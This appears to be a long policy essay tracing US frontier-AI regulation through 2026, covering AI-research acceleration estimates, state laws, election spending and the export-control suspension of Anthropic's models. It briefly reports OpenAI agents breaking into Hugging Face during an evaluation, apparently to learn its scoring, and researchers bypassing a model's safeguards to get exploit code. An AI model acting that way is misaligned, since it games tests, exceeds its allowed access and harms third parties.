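On LeCun's assumptions, a model with a 50 percent chance of finishing a five-hour task has a 13 percent chance of making a fatal error in each hour. For a 40-hour task, the hourly chance is 1.7 percent. Models must have become much less likely to make mistakes or much better at recovering from them. These figures are rough. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that moving from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. The early part of the trend is therefore less impressive, but the gains of 2026 came on longer tasks, where difficulty rose more steadily with length.

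Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that benchmark scores would run ahead of practical usefulness, not that task length would reach a limit. Their prediction still seems to be true. Faisal reported that no model reached the required standard on work that needed judgment. The research group Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard the group sets for its employees.

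One of their most specific predictions was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events. They reasoned that chance plays a large part in such events and that good forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. An AI system that only matched a good team would not refute the prediction.

The evidence on cyberattacks is unsettled. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that automated tools for finding software flaws tend to favor defenders, who can search their own systems first. In 2026, the year Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed Washington, they still pointed out that free tools had been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years. But they also wrote that AI might upset the balance again, and that schools, hospitals and power grids were at real risk. A small hospital often can't use a better tool the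 day it comes out, as a company with a security team can.

The claim that risk comes mainly from deployment has held up worst. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored. The essay had predicted that tests would expose badly behaved systems before anyone relied on them. In a sense this test did, but it also harmed another company. In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Sinha (2026) called the warnings that followed a panic about "rogue synthetic minds" and argued that such metaphors distort policy. That criticism of the language may be fair, but it doesn't change the fact that the break-in happened.

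### Automating AI research

The essay predicted that AI would take over AI research gradually, with no single moment at which models began to improve themselves. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analyzing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and that including other companies' models gave 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was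 low, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

Kapoor, Narayanan and many co-authors ran their own test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary by members of the team, the agents dropped promising ideas on the basis of poor data, and both finished with more than half of their budget for calls to AI models unspent. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The summary also acknowledges that its authors' known position in this debate could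 have influenced the work.

The summary explains why bottlenecks matter with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole job becomes

1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p ÷ s]

times faster. Speeding up half of the work a hundredfold only about doubles the overall pace, but speeding up 90 percent of it gives a ninefold gain. The doubling at Anthropic is compatible with a firm bottleneck. It could equally be an early stage of something much faster, and Lorica notes that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. The prediction of gradual change has held so far, without telling us much about 2027.

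Narayanan has since qualified the theory. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself, and added, "We're not AI skeptics." In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published that November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organization to study the question. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. The exception for a break with the past makes the theory harder to refute, but less reassuring to a legislator who worries mainly about such a break.

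### Why motives do not settle the question

Salvaggio, who is skeptical about self-improving AI, says that Anthropic commissioned the METR report, that METR has close ties to the industry, and that Anthropic was about to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models. These interests don't show whether the research sped up.

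The capture argument and the argument that the risk is overstated are independent. A company could exaggerate a real danger to get rules that handicap its rivals, and another could sincerely believe in a danger that does not exist and lobby for equally harmful rules. Neither lobbying records nor proof that every executive is sincere would therefore settle whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right. The two arguments also call for different remedies. A legislature worried about capture can exempt small companies or hire independent experts, but if the risk is negligible, even a perfectly drafted law wastes money.

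## 2025: China, state laws and election money

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. Opponents of frontier regulation could now argue against it without claiming that the risk was small. They said that with a Chinese laboratory so close behind, any rule that slowed American companies might make them lose their lead.

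### The race with China

DeepSeek's costs attracted as much attention as its results. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the company spent about $6 million on training, compared with roughly $100 million for its American competitors. The full cost of development was probably much higher. The company used H800 chips, which Nvidia had slowed down to satisfy American export controls.

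Three weeks later, at an international AI summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". CIO Dive reported that he also wanted the summit's conversations to have a "deregulatory flavor". R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech and called it a significant departure from the pessimistic mood of earlier summits. Companies adopted the theme too. In March OpenAI, whose chief executive had asked senators for licensing two years earlier, warned the White House of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

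The argument depends on several premises, and Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, disputes most of them. One is that safety rules slow developers down enough to matter. Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped create Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD. That comparison is weak, because safety reports don't create demand for a particular product the way emissions rules did for electric cars. A research review that Abiri cites supports the more modest claim that environmental rules have generally had small effects on competitiveness.

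*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to think regulation might help. It models a game in which one company builds a general-purpose AI system, another adapts it to a specialized use, and a regulator sets minimum safety standards before either begins. Suitable standards for both companies can improve both safety and performance, because each company can count on the other to do its part. Weak standards for the specialist alone can make the technology less safe, which is a problem for proposals to regulate only uses. The model shows that these outcomes are possible but doesn't show that they are common.

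How much a rule slows developers depends on whether it delays releases or research. If American laboratories lead by six months, a one-month review before each release would cut their lead in released models to five months and hold it there, because research would continue during the reviews. A rule that slowed research by 5 percent would shorten the lead by only about 0.6 months in the first year, but the losses would add up and eliminate the lead after ten years. A requirement to publish a safety framework probably would not delay releases or slow research.

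Opponents of regulation also assume that America's lead over China is worth protecting. Abiri argues that the lead disappears too quickly to justify giving up safeguards. On Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Yet the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

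Users' votes may miss differences that show up only on hard tasks. Even a short lead could be valuable if the leading models speed up the development of their successors, or if defenders use the extra months to fix vulnerable software. Abiri's evidence also weakens the case for safeguards on American models, because if capabilities spread to competitors within months, those safeguards hold back determined attackers for only that long.

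The opponents have a good deal of support for their remaining premise, that China will not restrain itself if America does. Abiri writes that Chinese officials endorse responsible AI in general terms but resist any framework that might contain their country's progress. Abiri also notes that the only binding commitment in the declaration from the first AI safety summit, in 2023, was to meet again. Still, Beijing has kept its rules on content and security for Chinese developers, even while shielding companies from new procedural burdens.

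The problem resembles an arms race. Suppose each country gains 2 units of advantage by dropping its safety rules, but doing so creates dangers that do 1.5 units of harm to both countries. A country that acts alone comes out 0.5 ahead, so both drop their rules. Each then suffers 3 units of harm and ends up 1 unit worse off. This is roughly what Abiri means by "mutually assured deregulation", and the remedy would be an agreement that each side could verify. But if most of the danger stays at home, a country can lose by dropping its rules whatever its rival does. If it does itself 2.5 units of harm, for instance, it is 0.5 worse off even before its rival responds. Dropping requirements to protect unreleased weights is a clear example, because a thief who copies the weights can quickly end the country's lead.

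### The patchwork argument and the fight over preemption

The race argument strengthened an older complaint about state laws. A developer usually releases one model across the whole country, so in practice the model has to satisfy every state's law. If all 50 states pass different laws, the company has to pay for legal work and documents for each one, and the strictest state may decide what people in the other states can use.

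Even state laws that look identical can cover different models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that states could count training computation differently. Suppose a training run uses 8 × 10^25 operations, and a crash forces the developer to spend another 3 × 10^25 repeating lost work. The model would exceed the usual threshold of 10^26 only in states that count the repeated work. States might also disagree about whether to count computation used to generate artificial training data.

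The cost of complying with state laws depends on how much they differ. If complying with one law costs $5 million a year, complying with 50 incompatible ones costs $250 million, which is 0.5 percent of revenue for a company earning $50 billion and 50 percent for one earning $500 million. If the states copy one another, the total stays close to $5 million. The argument supports a single national rule better than it supports having no rule, and preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, could produce either.

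Congress first considered blocking state AI laws without a federal rule to replace them. On May 22, 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters warned that without the moratorium the United States would lose the AI race to China. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the moratorium as a condition of federal broadband money and negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, who then withdrew her support. *Why the Trump Administration's Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes her explanation that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed national ones on children's safety and online privacy.

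On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, since Cruz himself voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed. The vote is also weak evidence of what senators thought of frontier regulation, because the moratorium would have blocked many other kinds of AI law, including the ones Blackburn cared about.

President Trump tried another route that December. He signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and California's SB 53 took effect on schedule in January 2026. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* cites an Axios report that administration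 officials had also pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon AI safety bills.

Few supporters of state laws think 50 different regimes would be ideal. Public First Action, an advocacy group that Anthropic helps to fund, opposes efforts to freeze state laws "without adequate federal safeguards", as WYSU (2026) reported. The two sides could therefore agree that a national standard is needed but disagree entirely about what should be in it.

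### SB 53, the RAISE Act and a company below the line

By then, California and New York had each passed a law that avoided many of the objections to SB 1047. California's SB 53 addresses the complaint about missing standards by letting each large developer write its own safety framework, which it must then follow. It does not ban releasing weights, and its $500 million revenue threshold spares most startups. The law also stops California's cities and counties from adding their own frontier AI rules.

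New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores, was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought most of the text into line with SB 53. Some differences remain, such as the deadline for reporting a serious safety incident, which is 72 hours in New York and usually 15 days in California. A company that reports within 72 hours will normally meet both deadlines, so these two laws are weak evidence of an unmanageable patchwork.

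SB 53's revenue threshold also exempts some developers of very capable models from some of the law's duties. In June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a report from the US government's AI testing center. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, about a fifth of the threshold. A company of that size has to report serious incidents and publish basic information about each new frontier model, but it does not have to publish a safety framework or summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. If Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 with fewer than 10^26 operations, SB 53 imposes no duties on it.

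Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022. At that rate, it would reach $210 million in 2026 and $420 million in 2027, and pass $500 million in 2028. Yet investors valued the company at $65 billion in July 2026, more than 600 times its 2025 revenue. Compliance costs of $5 million would equal nearly 5 percent of that revenue but less than 0.01 percent of the company's value, so the exemption spares Z.ai a cost it could easily afford.

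Z.ai would have narrowly met the $100 million revenue threshold in the early version of SB 53. Its case shows that revenue is a poor measure of both danger and ability to pay when investors cover a company's costs. Legislators may still have been right to raise the threshold, since a lower one would have burdened some companies with far less money behind them. It is also unclear whether California could enforce its law against a company in Beijing.

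Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies according to how much they spend each year on AI research or computing, instead of regulating models or their uses. Governments already supervise banks and insurers as companies, because their products change too quickly for rules written around each one. OpenAI's o1-mini, for instance, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's compute threshold. A rule that applied to OpenAI as a company would have covered it.

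Such a rule could also cover conduct that has little to do with any particular model, such as protecting new algorithms from theft or watching for employees who might sabotage safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how demanding the requirements should be. Ball joined the White House's science office after co-writing the paper, so interest in regulating frontier developers extends beyond the administration's critics.

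Spending is a better measure than revenue for a company like Z.ai, which can raise a lot of money before it sells much. But a threshold high enough to cover only the five to ten American companies that Ball and Ramakrishnan have in mind might miss a foreign developer that spends less. And once a company has published a model's weights, thousands of small groups can modify it, none of which will spend anywhere near a sensible threshold. Continuous supervision of a few large companies also creates the close relationship that worries economists who study regulatory capture.

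There is little good evidence on what these laws cost, and neither side has shown whether the burden is heavy or negligible. Developers do not publish what they spend on complying with SB 53, and much of the work started before the law, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety frameworks. Their extra costs are for legal review, formal reports and keeping promises they might otherwise have dropped. As a rough guess, ten additional employees at $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year, but the total would be far higher if a dispute with the state delayed a product. A company writing its first framework would also pay more than one that already had a safety team.

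### Safety as a strategy

Two weeks after California's governor signed SB 53, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks was responding to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). He also called Anthropic "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging startups.

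Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a week later that the company preferred a uniform federal standard to a patchwork of state laws. He said it had supported SB 53 partly because the law exempted smaller companies, and that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

The exemption is a good answer to the claim about startups but a weaker one to the broader charge, because a company that already publishes a safety framework can still gain from a law that makes its large competitors do the same. But to support an accusation of capture, Sacks needed to identify a requirement in SB 53 that served Anthropic at the public's expense, and he did not. The accusation also fits poorly with Anthropic's record. In 2024 Amodei argued in response to SB 1047 that the immaturity of AI testing was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively,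 too early". A company trying to shut out competitors with strict rules would have had more reason to welcome that bill as it stood.

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, quote the same response as evidence for nearly the opposite accusation, that AI companies use the language and tools of safety to keep binding rules away. They borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between mechanisms of avoidance, which place an activity outside an existing law, and mechanisms of change, which influence future laws. As an example of avoidance, a company that trains on artificial data may argue that privacy law no longer applies because the data describes no real person.

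Safety testing can lead officials to accept voluntary commitments in place of legal duties. Companies promise to add certain protections if a model reaches a certain level of danger. They present their tests as rigorous science, then tell legislators that the science is too young for strict rules, and officials come to depend on the companies' expertise. Yew and Judge compare this process to firefighters burning a strip of land to stop a larger fire. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, noted that Anthropic and OpenAI signed voluntary testing agreements with the US government in August 2024, while large parts of the industry were fighting SB 1047.

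Companies can also use open models to argue for lighter regulation. Google asked European officials to exempt open-source software from the AI Act, arguing that it was important to innovation, and the final law included an exemption. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, asked for open-source exceptions throughout SB 1047. Yew and Judge observe that Meta, which called its Llama models "open source", stood to benefit from a loose definition of the term.

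Yew and Judge's argument is about effects more than motives, and they do not claim that the safety techniques fail. This makes the argument hard to test, because if every safety measure counts as an attempt to avoid regulation, a responsible company and a cynical one look identical. The argument is most convincing where a particular company used a particular technique to ask for a weaker rule, as Google did in Europe. SB 53 could fit the argument or contradict it. The law adopts the companies' own approach, as Yew and Judge would expect, but it also lets the state enforce promises that companies could otherwise quietly abandon.

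### What the money bought

Both camps prepared for the 2026 congressional elections by forming super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in hand or promised. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors. Public First, which favors stronger safeguards, launched a few months later. Amodei gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit but barred it from spending the money on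 elections.

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. About a third went into the June primary for a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan, where Bores was a candidate. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, which the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) linked to his sponsorship of the RAISE Act. Public First and other groups spent about $19 million supporting him. Fortune (2026) reported that he lost to Micah Lasher, who told supporters that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you", meaning the two AI companies.

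Leading the Future could call the result a victory, although the seat went to Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and wanted regulation. The side that spent more than twice as much as the other lost. Bores said afterward that the race had shown AI to be a central political issue.

Both networks mostly backed winners in the primaries, but White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains why such records mean little. An article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office counted 25 primary winners among the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed, with two still waiting for their elections, and reported that every candidate Public First supported had won except Bores. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that served as the model for Leading the Future, claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was a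 clear or likely favorite, but only ten of the 18 competitive ones. A group can raise its success rate by giving small sums to candidates who are going to win anyway.

The AI networks became cautious after New York. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Observers told Sledge that the industry had realized how unpopular it was. Sam Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Two committees linked to Leading the Future then spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million left.

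Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, connects voters' anger about data centers with Democratic victories in an election that gave the party control of Congress. Voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. But someone can oppose a data center because of electricity prices, noise or water without having an opinion about biological weapons. Most Republicans whom either AI network supported in close races lost, probably more because it was a bad year for Republicans than because of either network's policies.

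Polls measure public support for regulation more directly. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development. The Pew Research Center found that 58 percent worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21 percent worried more that it would go too far. The questions did not mention a particular law or describe the consequences of slower development. Someone who wants "rules for AI safety" might support SB 53, a ban on deepfakes or both. Majorities, like companies, can also be wrong about technical risks.

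The donations are good evidence of what the donors want. They also suggest that Andreessen and Horowitz expect future rules to cost much more than SB 53 does, since $50 million would pay a $5 million annual compliance bill for ten years. But they are poor evidence about whether AI is dangerous. A donation would be informative about the risk only if the donor's likelihood of giving depended on whether the risk was real. An investor who profits from light regulation has a reason to give either way, and so does a developer who profits from strict regulation.

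A company that funds a campaign for rules it would have to obey gives slightly better evidence of sincerity, though sincere people are often wrong. Financial interest matters more when the public has to take someone's word for a fact. If a developer reports that its unreleased model passed a safety test, or an investor says that a rule drove a startup out of business, their financial interest is a good reason to ask for the test results or the startup's accounts.

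## 2026: release controls without a statute

Six months after President Trump ordered a legal campaign against state AI laws, his administration took two of the most capable American models off the market. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, so officials relied on requests to companies, export rules written for other technologies, and a framework they declined to publish.

### From Mythos to the June order

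The change began with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model could find complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic credited it with finding thousands of flaws. About 50 companies had access. When Anthropic wanted to raise that to 120, the White House objected on security grounds, according to Platformer, while the National Security Agency (NSA) was using the model to search Microsoft's products for weaknesses. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give early access to their models to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center. Less than a year earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had removed "safety" from the center's name and complained that officials had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation.

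Trump was due to sign an executive order on May 21 but rejected the draft hours beforehand. He reportedly did so after David Sacks, by then his former AI adviser, raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The draft had asked developers for access up to 90 days before release, and the version Trump signed on June 2 reduced this to up to 30 days.

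The official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), provides for a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, which the director of the NSA uses to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. But this limit applies only to that section, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, one of which the Commerce Department used ten days later.

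### Nineteen days offline

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners working on cyber defense. On June 12, the US government directed Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

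The concern came from researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company gave other models the same tasks, several weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration.

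This is the kind of marginal-risk argument that defenders of open-weight models had been making since 2024, applied here to a closed model. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had much to gain from the result, but it named the models it tested, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. If the result is right, the withdrawal did very little to reduce what attackers could do, since they could have used one of the other models.

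Commerce let approved organizations back onto Mythos 5 on June 26, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also rejected more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for government research. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*.

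### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick's Commerce Department had sent an "is informed" letter, a confidential document notifying one company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the restriction may also have been unlawful. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreign nationals from everywhere. To cover those inside the United States, it had to rely on the concept of a "deemed export", which treats releasing technology to a foreigner on American soil as exporting it to that person's home country. But the export agency had explained in 2016 that potential access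 to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal how the technology works. Fable's users receive answers to their questions without seeing the model's weights.

Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, so access amounts to a slow release. But the same regulations exclude compiled software from the definition of a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it with enough effort. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, a week before Commerce lifted the controls.

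Four members of the House, two from each party, had already written to Lutnick. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026) asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first. It also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get its models back, who would decide, and whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that export law requires before officials control an emerging technology. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and none was required.

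### A framework nobody could read

The framework for early access was ready by its deadline at the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4 officials went through the framework with invited companies and told them the public would not see it.

Outsiders know about the controls only from people who were briefed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a covered model had to be closed, state of the art and a risk to national security, with no clear definition of the last two. During a review of up to 30 days, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit its own employees' access. The limit on employees' access matters because an unreleased OpenAI model had taken part in that summer's break-in at Hugging Face. Many earlier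 proposals had neglected companies' internal use of their models.

The framework does not cover open models and explicitly places no restrictions on them after release. It therefore provides for review of models the government could already recall, as it had shown in June, but not of those it could never recall. Officials may have expected little cooperation from Chinese developers in a voluntary program, or they may not have wanted to discourage American developers from publishing weights.

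Smaller laboratories were unsure whether the exclusion helped them. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that it spares them a month's wait but may lead customers to prefer closed models that Washington has reviewed. Websites had shown a similar preference for big suppliers after the GDPR. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) raised the more basic problem that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer for a process they knew almost nothing about. A month later, it was still unclear what counted as a covered model and how a company should approach the government, according to another Axios report, *Scoop* (2026).

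### Licensing in practice

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law. Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the left-leaning think tank, accepts that no single step would be enough, but says that together they let the president decide what standard a model has to meet, who gets it early and when everyone else gets it.

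| Date in 2026 | What happened | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| June 2 | Trump signs the order on early access | Executive order; companies may decline |
| June 12 | Commerce requires a license for foreign nationals to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding letter under export rules |
| June 26 | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to selected partners | Government request |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts its controls on Anthropic's models | Export decision, after Anthropic makes commitments |
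| July 8 | Axios reports a "green light" for the broad launch of GPT-5.6 | Unclear |
| August 4 | Officials brief companies on the framework | Voluntary and unpublished |

Only the June 12 letter compelled anyone to act. Conner argues that it changed what a government request meant. A company that has just watched a competitor lose its best product is unlikely to refuse one. OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. Altman called the limited launch bad news and said the government had requested it.

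No rule required approval before every release, so a company could in principle have launched without asking and waited to see what Commerce did. The argument is still persuasive for the few laboratories at the frontier, because in practice they faced the same question as under licensing, whether officials would allow the launch. People who agree on little else reached a similar conclusion. In *What Should Be Done*, a late-June essay in Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball called the June order the start of an involuntary approval system. Ball had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and was about to join OpenAI. Nolan reported that Adam Thierer, by then at the R Street Institute, complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

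### Criteria, appeals and favors

Ball's first complaint was that nobody knew what a developer had to do to get approval, including the officials who gave it. He doubted that they could write a good standard soon. None of the administration officials he knew had worked on frontier AI. Senior officials had hired someone with experience at OpenAI and Anthropic to run CAISI and fired him within days, and much of its staff had reportedly been ordered to stop work. Ball expected officials to refuse every request for a general release until a standard existed. But Fable and GPT-5.6 were both on general release within about two weeks. Officials had still not published a standard, so the next developer would not know what approval required.

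There was also no published route of appeal, and Anthropic got its models back by negotiating. The June order gives nobody a right to sue over how agencies carry it out. That clause is standard in executive orders, but it matters more when the order is the only public document.

Conner worries that a power like this invites favoritism. Officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, or hold back a model while letting a competitor in which the president's family had invested release its own. Platformer reported fears that the administration would refuse releases to models it considered "woke". These cases are hypothetical, but the suspicion about Anthropic had a stronger basis, because the Defense Department had been fighting the company since February over the terms for military use of its models.

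Two weeks later, however, officials also asked OpenAI to restrict a model, which fits a general alarm about cyber capabilities better than a grudge against Anthropic. But OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received a legal order. Without the criteria or the evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether this difference reflected the risks of the models or the companies' political connections. Conner himself allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

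Delay is the easiest objection to put in dollars. Ball points out that a developer earns back much of a model's enormous training cost in the few months before competitors catch up and margins shrink. A model might bring in $1 billion a month, after running costs, for five months, and very little afterward. If its competitors keep to their own schedules, a one-month delay would cost $1 billion, a fifth of the total. Fable's 19-day delay would cost about an eighth. If every leading developer has to wait a month, though, the five months of high earnings would mostly just start later.

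The loss is therefore greatest when the government holds back only one company, as in June, or when the competitor is a foreign developer outside the system. The August framework also makes some of the delay hard to avoid. Officials asked for models as close to launch as possible, which leaves the developer little useful work while it waits.

Ball also argued that limiting a model to a short list of approved users for a long time may leave its safeguards worse than they could have been, because developers learn how to adjust safeguards by watching large numbers of people use a model. He further objected that if only the government and a few large companies have the best AI, the people who already hold the most power gain more. Howard had made much the same argument against licensing in 2023.

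### Allies and startups

The administration's supporters in the technology industry disagreed publicly about the controls. Sacks wrote on X that Trump had been right a year earlier to put innovation first and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, called the controls "hugely bearish" for investors. But Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription company Every, thought it was very important for the government to be involved, provided it found the right balance. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, wanted clear regulation and said it was hard to build with "a moving target".

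Investors usually dislike regulation, but some asked for it. Companies can plan around a known rule with a known cost. Ball draws a comparison with the cryptocurrency industry, where even committed libertarians came to prefer clear rules after the Biden administration's enforcement campaign. These investors would not necessarily back any particular bill. The startup founder Siméon Campos told Axios that a published standard could also cause problems, because laboratories might train their models to pass the official tests.

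Startups had less say and fewer alternatives. Engine, which lobbies for startups, said in *Predicable, consistent policy and open source key to startup competitiveness* that the withdrawal had disrupted organizations using the models, and that small companies need to know the tools they build on will still be there as they grow. It gave no figures for lost customers or revenue, so the size of the harm is hard to judge. Fable had been available for only three days, which left little time to build products around it, and Anthropic's older models kept working throughout. Companies that had switched to Fable immediately were probably hit hardest.

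The lasting effect may be on which models startups choose next. The US government cannot switch off weights that a company has already downloaded, and Engine presented open models as a source of flexibility and control. But Engine also noted that the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July had revived talk of banning Chinese open models, so choosing open models carried a political risk too.

### Two readings of June

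Opponents of frontier regulation can treat these months as proof of what they predicted. Within ten days of announcing a voluntary program, the government had withdrawn a product worldwide over what its maker called a narrow flaw. Anyone who proposes a legal power to stop releases has to assume that officials like these will sometimes hold it. The opponents' argument explains how fast a limited program grew, and it fits the Civil Aeronautics Board's record with new airlines.

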